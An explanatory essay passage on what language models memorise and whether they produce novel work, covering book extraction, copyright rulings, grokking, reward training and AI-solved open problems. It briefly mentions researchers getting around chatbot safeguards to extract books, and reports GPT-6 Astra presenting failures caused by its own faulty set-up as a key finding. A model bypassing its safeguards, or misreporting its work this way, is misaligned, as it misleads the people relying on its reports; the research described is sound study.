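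The models memorised small collections completely. As the researchers added more sequences, the total memorised rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, the equivalent of some 36,000 sequences. Capacity grew roughly in proportion to model size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not used for memorisation.

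The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is not universal. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, warn against applying it to commercial models, which are far larger and trained very differently. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, measured using invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 for networks memorising random labels.

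Morris and colleagues then trained models on carefully deduplicated web text. According to them, a model memorises until its capacity is full, then memorises less about each text as it begins to generalise. Performance on new text got worse as the training set approached the model's capacity, and improved rapidly once the data exceeded it. One explanation they offer is that a model without room to store each text separately has to use the same information for several texts, which means learning regularities they share. Wang and colleagues dispute this order, since their networks generalised from the start of training and memorised later.

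When trained on enough data, the models completed training texts word for word no more often than texts they had never seen. Any text the researchers could still "extract" was predictable. Morris and colleagues also expect that nobody could use a typical modern model's loss to tell whether an average text was in its training data.

A simple calculation shows why. One version of Meta's Llama 3 has eight billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold

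8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits

The best compression of text that Badger and Neligeorge report is 0.54 bits per byte, or about 2 bits per token, since a token is about four bytes long. In that form the training text would take up

15 trillion × 2 = 30 trillion bits

The model therefore has room for about a thousandth of its training text, even if it stores nothing else. If it could use all 16 bits of every parameter for storage, it would still have room for less than half a percent.

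So the model can't be a reduced copy of all its training data. But this limit applies to the total, and a single book would use very little of the model's capacity. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, which would compress to about 146,000 bits. If 3.6 bits per parameter also holds for a model with 70 billion parameters, that model has room for more than a million books of this length. We therefore can't tell from a model's capacity whether it has stored a particular book.

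### Which books the models hold

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 publicly downloadable models on 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta and others had used for training. The researchers picked half of the 200 at random and chose the rest deliberately, including popular titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

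For overlapping passages in each book, they calculated the probability that a model, given 50 tokens, would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted anything above 0.1% as memorised. The threshold is low because even a model that gave every correct token a 90% probability would produce all 50 only about once in 200 attempts. As a check, they tested books published after Meta had trained the models. In one of these, no passage reached a ten-trillionth of one percent, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

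Most models had memorised little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised the most text, could reproduce only about 0.6% of passages sampled from Books3. Yet it had memorised almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984*. Given only the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it produced a nearly exact copy of the whole 304-page book. Most of the differences were in formatting and spelling, such as "Mom" for "Mum".

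The contrast with *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, is very large. Cooper and colleagues measured the share of each book that lies within passages a model would continue exactly at least 1% of the time, and the table gives their results. All three models had trained on both books.

| Model | *Harry Potter* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
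| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

Many books fall between these extremes, and for some of them the result depends on how long an opening the model is given. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce passages covering about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with openings of 50 tokens, and nearly 80% with openings of 800 tokens. These figures are therefore closer to a minimum than to the total the model stores. For some other books, the share levelled off well below 100% however long the opening was.

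Commercial chatbots are harder to study because outsiders can't see the probabilities and the companies try to block long quotations. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover 13 books from four commercial chatbots in August and September 2025. They counted only near-exact matches of at least 100 words. Their best attempts recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1.

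Those numbers can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each. They also had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1 but not those of the other two, and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. *Harry Potter* was also an extreme case. Claude produced nearly all of three more books, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, but most attempts to extract copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. None of the four models got past the opening of *The Duchess War*, a romance novel.

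*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models from different companies on 81 books and found that the models had memorised largely the same parts of the same books.

When a model has stored a book less exactly, its output can resemble the original without copying it. In *A Game of Thrones*, a tall, gaunt shadow with flesh as pale as milk comes out of a dark wood. In GPT-4.1's version, a tall, gaunt shadow also comes out of the trees, but with armour as pale as bone. Ahmed and colleagues rightly didn't count this as a copy. It is very close to what Ted Chiang meant by a blurry JPEG, but models from rival companies reproduced pages of *Harry Potter* exactly. Cooper and the legal scholar James Grimmelmann, whom Lemley and Cooper quote, amend Chiang's image to say that "not all parts of the JPEG are equally or completely blurry".

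Models store their training data unevenly, and this matters when judging what they can do. A model with no room for most of its training text may still have stored the answer to a particular exam question, especially a famous one.

### Why a few works are so sharp

Lemley and Cooper explain memorisation in terms of the model's probabilities. Many sensible sentences could begin with "Mr. and Mrs. Dursley", but Llama 3.1 70B gives overwhelming probability to the one that opens *Harry Potter*, then to the sentence after it, and so on through the book. For *Sandman Slim*, it spreads the probability over many continuations. When Lemley and Cooper gave the model the novel's first few sentences, it wrote its own plausible story, with the right name for the hero, instead of reproducing the text.

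The best-understood cause of memorisation is repetition. Copies and quotations of famous books appear across the web, and training can raise the probability of the same words each time they recur. As in the invented language of Wang and colleagues, memorising frequently repeated text shortens the total description. Repetition could explain why the seven largest models that Cooper and colleagues tested had all memorised the same two passages of *Beloved*, both of which contain famous lines that many websites repeat.

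Repetition also reconciles these results with those of Morris and colleagues, who had removed duplicates from their data. Their models memorised less about each item when trained on more text. But the Llama 3 models, which Meta trained on about ten times as much text as the Llama 1 models, hold more of particular books than Llama 1 models of similar size, perhaps because the larger collection contained more copies of those books.

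That can't be the whole explanation, though. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce passages covering about 49% of *The Alchemist*, by Paulo Coelho, while models of similar size from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba could reproduce about 4% and 6%. The companies may have used different numbers of copies, repeated the data more or less often during training, or filtered it differently, but they publish too little for outsiders to tell. Lemley and Cooper write that even the people who train the models generally don't know which texts a model has retained or where in its parameters.

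### Is the model itself a copy?

Developers have described their models both as compressing their training data and as not storing it. OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from", as quoted by Liu and colleagues. A year earlier, Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, boasted that his company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a file of two to four gigabytes. Lawyers for artists later quoted him in a complaint against the company.

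Courts care about the difference because it affects what counts as copying. If a model contains a copy of a novel, making or distributing the model may infringe copyright, even if nobody ever asks it for the novel. If the model is merely able to produce the text, the infringement happens when someone gets it to do so.

Two European courts reached opposite conclusions in November 2025. In London, the photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Stability AI had trained the model abroad, so the court had to decide whether the finished model was itself an infringing copy. The court ruled that it was not, and accepted that the model's weights (its parameters) "do not directly store the pixel values" of the training images.

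GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple requests. A Munich court held that the lyrics in the answers infringed copyright, and that the memorised lyrics inside the model were also copies. The ruling was still under appeal in the summer of 2026, according to Lemley and Cooper.

The two courts considered different models, evidence and laws, and both may have been right about the facts. Mostaque's figures work out at one or two bytes per image, which is far too little to store a photograph. The lyrics of a song might compress to a hundred bytes or so, and fans post the same lyrics on many websites. But an average of one or two bytes per image doesn't rule out that the model stores some images, just as the calculation for Llama 3 doesn't rule out that it stores *Harry Potter*. Researchers have recovered some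 training images from Stable Diffusion.

The Munich court took the same view again in July 2026, when GEMA won a case against Suno, an AI music company. The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* reports that the court barred Suno from producing close imitations of six German songs. They include "Atemlos" and "Mambo No. 5", according to n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026). The court reasoned that if someone can extract a song from the model, the model contains a copy of it, and compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) says this directly contradicts the London ruling.

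An MP3 is still a copy of a recording even though it leaves out part of it, so a model's version of a song can also be a copy even if it is inexact. The comparison is limited, though, because an MP3 plays the same song every time, while a model may reproduce a text on one attempt and write something else on the next.

American courts had not yet decided whether a model can contain a copy when Lemley and Cooper published their analysis. Two rulings in 2025 had found that training on copyrighted books can be fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. One went against Kadrey and other authors, who had sued Meta. In an earlier decision in that case, the judge had called it "nonsensical" to say that the Llama models themselves infringed the authors' copyright simply because they couldn't work without information from the books. The measurements support the judge about *Sandman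 Slim* but would not support him about *Harry Potter*.

Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to ask how easily someone can get the work out of the model. (Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, has represented AI companies in several of these cases, though not at the time of writing.) They compare the model with a word processor such as Microsoft Word, which contains every letter needed for *Hamlet*. Nobody would say that Word contains the play, because the user has to type in all of it. A stored document, by contrast, can be retrieved with just a file name. A few words are enough to get *Harry Potter* out of Llama 3.1 70B, so the model is much more like the stored document for that book, but like the word processor for *Sandman Slim*.

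The hard cases are works that a model reproduces once in a thousand attempts. Lemley and Cooper think the law would probably not treat the model as containing a copy of such a work. The 999 other answers do not already exist inside the model, so it seems odd to say that the thousandth does. But they also see a case against this view, because each of the other answers might have had a probability of one in a hundred million, and only training on the work explains why one particular text is so much more likely. The work may even be the most probable continuation, in which case a program that looks for the most probable text will find it every time.

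## Have models done things their training data did not contain?

Claim (c), that machine learning systems stay within the narrow tasks people set up for them, was strongest when people had to do almost everything by hand. Oren Etzioni counted five of the six components of a learning system as human work. For the cat-and-dog network, people likewise do five jobs: choosing the task, collecting the photographs, labelling them, designing the network and picking a measure of error. The computer then searches for parameters. Engineers have since automated some of these jobs almost completely and others hardly at all.

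### What people no longer have to supply

Etzioni's claim that AlphaGo could not learn chess without extensive human labour held for about eighteen months, until David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind presented AlphaZero in December 2017. AlphaGo had first trained on some 30 million positions from games between strong human players, but AlphaZero starts with only the rules of a board game.

AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces two things: a probability p for each legal move, and a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A search then explores 800 continuations and arrives at a better set of move probabilities, π. The program plays against itself in this way until the game ends with a result z. Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, training reduces

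(z − v)² − Σ π(m) log p(m)

where the sum runs over the moves m. The first part is small if the network forecast the result correctly. The second is a language model's log-loss again, with the moves that the search preferred in place of the word that came next. AlphaZero therefore produces both its own examples and its own labels.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, and the best program for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, after two. DeepMind used thousands of specialised chips, which did far more computation in that time than an ordinary computer could. Critics complained that Stockfish had played the first published match under poor settings. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind published a year later, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

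Etzioni could fairly have answered that people had to write AlphaZero as a new program, and that its chess network could not play shogi. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. People no longer had to supply examples and labels, but each trained network was as narrow as AlphaGo. The method also works only on tasks where a computer can determine who has won.

Language models removed the need for labelling in a different way, since ordinary text supplies the next word for the model to predict. Collecting the text is mostly automatic too, though people choose the sources and filter them. People still do much of the designing. Networks learn which patterns to look for, as Rodney Brooks noted in 2015, but researchers choose how the layers fit together and what the loss function measures. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concluded, on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval,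 that AI systems could not yet take over AI research and development.

That leaves the choice of task, which matters most for claim (c), and here language models made the largest difference.

### Tasks that nobody set up in training

In their 2020 paper on GPT-3, Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described what they called few-shot learning. The user types a few solved examples of a task, then an unsolved one, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. The cat-and-dog network would need new labels and another round of training for a new task, but GPT-3 needed only a few more lines of text.

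"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" describes a test of GPT-3 with invented words, which could not have been in the training data with those meanings. GPT-3 was told that to do a "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, and was asked for a sentence using the word. It wrote about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and started doing farduddles.

Brown and colleagues also checked whether GPT-3 had memorized the answers to addition problems. They searched the training data for 2,000 three-digit additions from their test and found only 17, less than 1%. GPT-3 got about 80% of the 2,000 right. Its failures to carry a one, which Ted Chiang criticized, also look more like errors in calculation than in memory.

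"Learning" may be too strong a word for some of this. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues gave language models examples with randomly chosen labels, such as a positive film review marked "negative". On a range of classification tasks, the models did almost as well as with correct labels. Apparently the examples showed them which task to perform, and the ability to perform it came from earlier training. This weakens the claim that the models learned a new skill from the prompt, but it doesn't make claim (c) right, because nobody had set up those tasks in the earlier training.

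Programs also improved on Etzioni's science test, on which none had scored above 60% in 2016. In 2019 his institute announced a system called Aristo that answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions on such an exam, excluding those with diagrams. Most of the improvement came from language models that had first been trained on general text.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Nobody designed the full version of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, to do arithmetic. Given examples, it still got about 80% of three-digit additions right, while the version with 13 billion parameters got fewer than 10% right.

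In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such cases and called them emergent abilities, meaning abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. On an exam covering 57 subjects, models with up to about ten billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 billion or more did much better. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. If so, the failures of existing systems were a poor guide to what the next one would do.

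Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo objected in 2023 that the jumps came from the way researchers had marked the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, then

probability of a correct answer = p¹⁰

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|
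| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

If a test gives credit only when all ten tokens of an answer are right, a model that improves from 0.50 to 0.80 accuracy per token has learned a great deal, but its score rises only to 0.11. The smaller improvement from 0.80 to 0.95 then raises the score to 0.60, and someone who sees only the scores will think an ability has appeared suddenly. When Schaeffer and colleagues re-marked GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the sudden jump became a fairly steady improvement. They found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests involved just two all-or-nothing ways of marking. They also made image networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by marking them just as strictly.

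This explains many of the jumps well, but it isn't evidence against the abilities themselves. A model that gets 60% of answers completely right can do something that a model at 11% mostly can't, and a sum or a computer program usually needs to be completely right. Forecasting also remained hard. Somebody who had measured accuracy per token in 2019 could have extended the curve, but would have had to know which measure to use for each ability before anyone had seen it.

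Later work has found jumps that the marking doesn't explain. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tests, models do no better than chance until their loss on ordinary text falls below a certain level, and then improve, even with graded marking. In 2025 Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained the same small networks many times from different random starting points. Some runs learned the task and others didn't, with few in between. The share of successful runs changed gradually as the networks grew, but anyone who trained only one network of each size could see a sudden breakthrough. Developers usually train only one large model of each size because of the expense.

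David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argued in 2025 that a surprising score isn't enough to justify the word "emergence" as scientists use it in other fields. They also wanted evidence that the network had developed a simpler internal description of its task. Predicting what models would be good at was still hard in 2026. That August, the Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers tried to identify the kinds of mathematics that suit language models in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026). He could rule out some bad answers but had no crisp classification.

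### A network that went from a list to a rule

Krakauer and colleagues' demand can be met in at least one case, a tiny network that learned to add. It comes from research on grokking, which is what Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI called it when a network generalises long after memorising its training data. In one of their experiments, a network got its training examples right within about a thousand steps but needed close to a million to get unseen ones right.

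In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what happens inside such a network. Their network added numbers "modulo 113", which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon memorized those but did very badly on the rest. After thousands more passes through the same examples, it solved almost all the sums it had not been trained on.

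The network had come to represent each number as an angle. For a few whole numbers k, it used w = 2πk/113 and combined the angles with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

The network then gave each possible answer c a score that depended on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when a + b and c are the same hour on the clock. Its training data contained only sums and answers, and nobody had built trigonometry into the network. When Nanda and colleagues disrupted the parts of the calculation that used those angles, performance collapsed.

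The trigonometric rule had been growing steadily while the score on unseen sums stayed low. The score rose when the network removed the memorised list, so the sudden change had a gradual cause, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. Training also penalised large parameters, and the rule incurred a smaller penalty than the list. This preference for the rule resembles the minimum description length principle.

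Longer training does not always lead a network to the rule. The largest of Wang and colleagues' networks went from using the grammar of their invented language to memorising sentences. Modular addition also has an exact rule and no exceptions. But the experiment does rule out the general claim that a network trained only to fit examples must end up with only a record of them.

### Training on answers that a computer can check

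A language model in its main phase of training lowers its loss by giving a higher probability to words that somebody wrote. Developers now add a stage in which the model trains on its own attempts at problems:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem.
2. A program checks each one and gives it a reward, say 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The optimizer makes the attempts that did better than average more probable, and the others less so.

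In one common version, the size of the adjustment depends on

A = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two attempts out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an A of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so each of the rare successes has a larger effect than a failure. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that problem.

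Donald Michie did much the same with beads and matchboxes around 1960, which lends some support to Kosko's bet on old algorithms and faster computers. Training a language model this way differs from next-word prediction in where the information comes from. The model generates the attempts itself, and a checker, such as a program that runs its code or verifies each line of its proof, sorts the good from the bad. The model can learn a method that appears nowhere in its original text, provided that it stumbles on the method at least once and the checker can recognise the result. Its parameters then hold more than a summary of existing text.

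The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had taken a model trained only to predict text and rewarded it for correct answers to mathematical and programming problems, without showing it worked solutions. On a difficult American school competition, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

Yang Yue and colleagues argued later that year that such training mostly brings out what is already there. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt solves it at least once in k attempts with probability

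1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues found that, given a few hundred attempts, models that had not yet been trained with rewards solved at least as many problems as the trained ones. Reward training had made good answers more common, but the original models could already produce them. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia then trained a model for much longer on more varied tasks, and reported that it could solve some tasks the original model could not, however many attempts the original had.

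I find Yue and colleagues' result convincing for the short training runs they studied. But saying that the original model could already solve a problem means little if the number of attempts has no limit, because a language model gives every string of words some tiny probability. The original model could in principle have produced any proof in mathematics. If training raises the chance of success from one in 10³⁰ to one in ten, the model has, for practical purposes, acquired the ability.

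### Open problems

Open problems are a better test of novelty than exam questions, provided that no solution has already been published. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, pointed out that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about, which was useful but not evidence of new mathematics.

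The results of 2026 are hard to explain in that way. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model on 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, and that by OpenAI's count it completely solved 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. About 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs and repaired fourteen.

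One of the papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture is about networks of points, each of which must be given one of k colours. Each link between two points has a rule by which the colour of either point determines the right colour for the other. It is easy to find out whether all the rules can be satisfied, by trying each colour at one point and following the links to colour the rest. The conjecture concerns networks where a few rules must be broken. It holds that for any small positive numbers ε and δ, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell a network in which some colouring satisfies at least a share 1 − ε of the rules from one in which no colouring satisfies more than a share δ. "NP-hard" means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

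Many other results depended on the conjecture. The best-known fast method for splitting a network in two to cut as many links as possible guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee more unless P = NP. The proof has a Lean certificate. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. She complained that the paper was almost unreadable without help from an AI, and said it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing information with so much redundancy that a few random checks reveal errors. Moshkovitz said this one was neither the long code nor the short code, which researchers already had.

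Three weeks later, OpenAI announced a result that contradicted an assumption built into a large part of the literature. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of conditions such as "x or y or not z", each with three terms, can all hold together. With n yes-or-no variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, said that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm needs time of at least 2^(cn). Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of the new algorithm for n variables and m conditions as

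(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The O stands for constants that don't depend on n or m. Dividing the second exponent by n leaves log log n / √log n, which approaches zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any proposed c. The algorithm also counts the solutions.

The algorithm won't make computing faster in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the original paper's settings that it tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman, and that results that relied on the hypothesis may still be true for other reasons.

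It is an unusually clean test of novelty, though. Researchers had spent a quarter of a century deriving results from the hypothesis, and Fortnow's co-blogger had just published a book full of them. A system that only averaged what people had written about 3-SAT would have tended to support the hypothesis. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the company's model also found the core of a separate refutation on 16 October, without human input and after producing 14 million tokens. Researchers then worked with the model on the presentation.

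On 2 December, Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem. An operator moves the points of a space linearly, as a matrix does, and a subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a point out of it. Every operator on a complex space with a finite number of dimensions greater than one has an invariant line. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, which has lengths and angles like ordinary space, also has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. Claude showed that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has no such subspace.

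Such counterexamples were already known for Banach spaces, a more general family, so it mattered which kind of space the formal proof covered. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the proof, ran it through three independent checkers, and confirmed that its statement is about Hilbert spaces.

To check whether these results were lucky hits among thousands of open problems, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The most in any earlier year was four. The 32 include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved on 20 November, working with internal Claude models.

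The same count can be used to test a popular explanation, that computers are good at searching for counterexamples but not at proving general statements. Counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share in the October release, 78 out of 372, or 21%. Gowers had already rejected the explanation in August, when OpenAI had announced only ten major results.

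A model that solves 372 of 4,000 problems leaves over 90% unsolved, and nobody has explained how the problems it solves differ from the rest.

### Research without an answer key

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave models some of its own work, such as planning a research project, analysing data and designing a chart. Staff marked the results by the standard they expect of employees. The October round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average and that no model did well enough to take over a task.

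When GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models, it allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities, whereas a capable research assistant would have suspected a problem with the set-up.

A second round in November included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the standard on any task, though Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also ranked their own output above better work by people.

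This is the best recent evidence for a limited version of claim (c). It comes from a handful of tasks at one organisation, and the models were publicly available, whereas the most striking mathematics came from unreleased models with a lot of computing time. But I doubt that computing time explains the whole difference. Epoch's research tasks, unlike mathematics, have no checker. No program can determine whether a proposed experiment is worth doing, so training by reward is much harder to apply. Hong and colleagues also noticed that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those requiring judgement.

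People had also chosen the problems in October's release. Nicholas Williams, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), pointed out that mathematicians have to work out what the good conjectures should be as well as solve open problems. The only part of claim (c) that still holds is that people set most of the tasks. The tasks are no longer narrow, and agents do not always keep to them.

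### Is it all recombination?

Someone can accept all these results and still say that the models only rearranged what people had written. Some of the proofs fit that description quite well. In October, OpenAI's model proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis at the time. Leech and colleagues note that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Anthropic's paper on 3-SAT cites 92 works, including a survey of the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system that is not an obvious source of a faster algorithm.

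Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that the models' solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart" had used his own work, two papers built on his favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He called the solutions deeply creative. He also repeated a saying among mathematicians that they have only a few tricks and apply them again and again. Dismissing the models' solutions because they recombine known methods would also rule out a good deal of human mathematics.

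"Recombination" also leaves out the difficult part, which is choosing what to combine. Suppose that a proof needs ten known results in the right order, out of a library of 100,000. There are about 10⁵⁰ possible sequences, and a computer that tried a billion every second would need more than 10³³ years to get through them. Picking out the right one takes

log₂ 10⁵⁰ ≈ 166 bits

of information. If nobody had ever put those ten results together, no text contained the whole of that choice. The model had to supply it, by recognising promising directions and checking where they led. (The figures are only an illustration, since real proofs also need new intermediate steps.)

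A stronger version of the reply is that every idea in a model's proof, not just every symbol or known theorem, was already in the training data. Evidence could count against this version. The code that Moshkovitz found bizarre is an obvious candidate, because she is a specialist who knew the existing codes and could not place it. But she was reacting on the first night, when by Aaronson's account hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs, and other specialists may yet trace the code to an obscure paper. If they search thoroughly and find no earlier source, then at least one idea was new and the stronger version is false.

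A more controlled test would be to train a model only on text from before a certain date and see whether it arrives at ideas that people had later. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested using a cutoff of 1911 and seeing whether the model could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. If it did, it would be hard to say that the model had only rearranged old physics without saying the same of Einstein. Failure would be less informative, because there is much less training text from before 1911.

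If any sequence of known symbols counts as recombination, neither test can show that a model did more than recombine. That definition, like Bender's description of a stochastic parrot, fits any output, so it can't support a forecast. Anyone who wants to make a forecast needs to name something that recombination can't produce. One fair choice would be a conjecture or definition that a model came up with unprompted and that mathematicians then chose to build on for years. None of the 372 problems in October's release called for one.

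## Do language models build internal models of the world?

Researchers can't tell from a correct answer how a network reached it, so they have also looked inside networks for anything resembling an internal model of the subject. Their results test one reading of the 2021 claim that a language model's text is not grounded in any model of the world.

*World model* has a working definition in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026). A language model contains one if researchers can recover some relevant property of the world behind the data from its internals, and if that internal information helps cause its predictions. (Engineers also use the name for a separate class of systems, the subject of papers such as *RolloutFaith* (2026), which simulate how a scene or a video game will change after an action. Developers use them to train game-playing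 programs and robots.)

### Reading a fact off a network

While a network processes its input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small model that tries to read one particular fact off those numbers. Suppose a network predicts moves in a board game, and researchers want to know whether it keeps track of square E6:

1. They feed it thousands of games and save one layer's activations after every move.
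2. An ordinary program works out what was on E6 at each of those moments: a black disc, a white disc or nothing.
3. They train the probe on most of these pairs of activations and answers.
4. They test it on the remaining pairs.

The simplest kind of probe is linear. For each possible answer, it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, then picks the answer with the highest score. The network itself doesn't change.

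If the probe does well on pairs it was not trained on, the information is somewhere in the activations, but the probe may have learned to compute some of it from them. One control is to repeat the procedure on an untrained network of the same design. Its random layers still pass on traces of the input, so a probe can often recover some of the information, and only the improvement over that score counts in favour of the trained network. Another control is to assign every word in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1 at random and train a probe to predict it. Nothing in the network's training would lead it to represent such a label, so a probe that succeeds must have memorised the words, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains.

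A probe can pass both controls and still detect information the network never uses. Similarly, in Judea Pearl's example, a barometer's reading helps predict a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. To test whether a network uses the information, researchers change the activations so that the probe gives a different answer, then run the later layers and see whether the output changes to match. If it does, those layers were using the information. According to *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026), the edit must also change the fact in question without damaging everything else. A random edit is a good comparison.

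### A board from lists of moves

The best-known experiment of this kind uses Othello, a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Discs can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from Othello games. Its vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square where a player can move (the four centre squares are filled at the start). They did not give it the rules or any description of the board, such as the fact that C4 is next to B4.

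One version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. When it continued games it had not seen, its first choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. A version trained on about 110,000 championship games chose an illegal move 5% of the time. To check that the network had not memorised games, Li and colleagues removed every game that began with a move to C5, about a quarter of all possible games, and retrained it, which gave an error rate of 0.02%.

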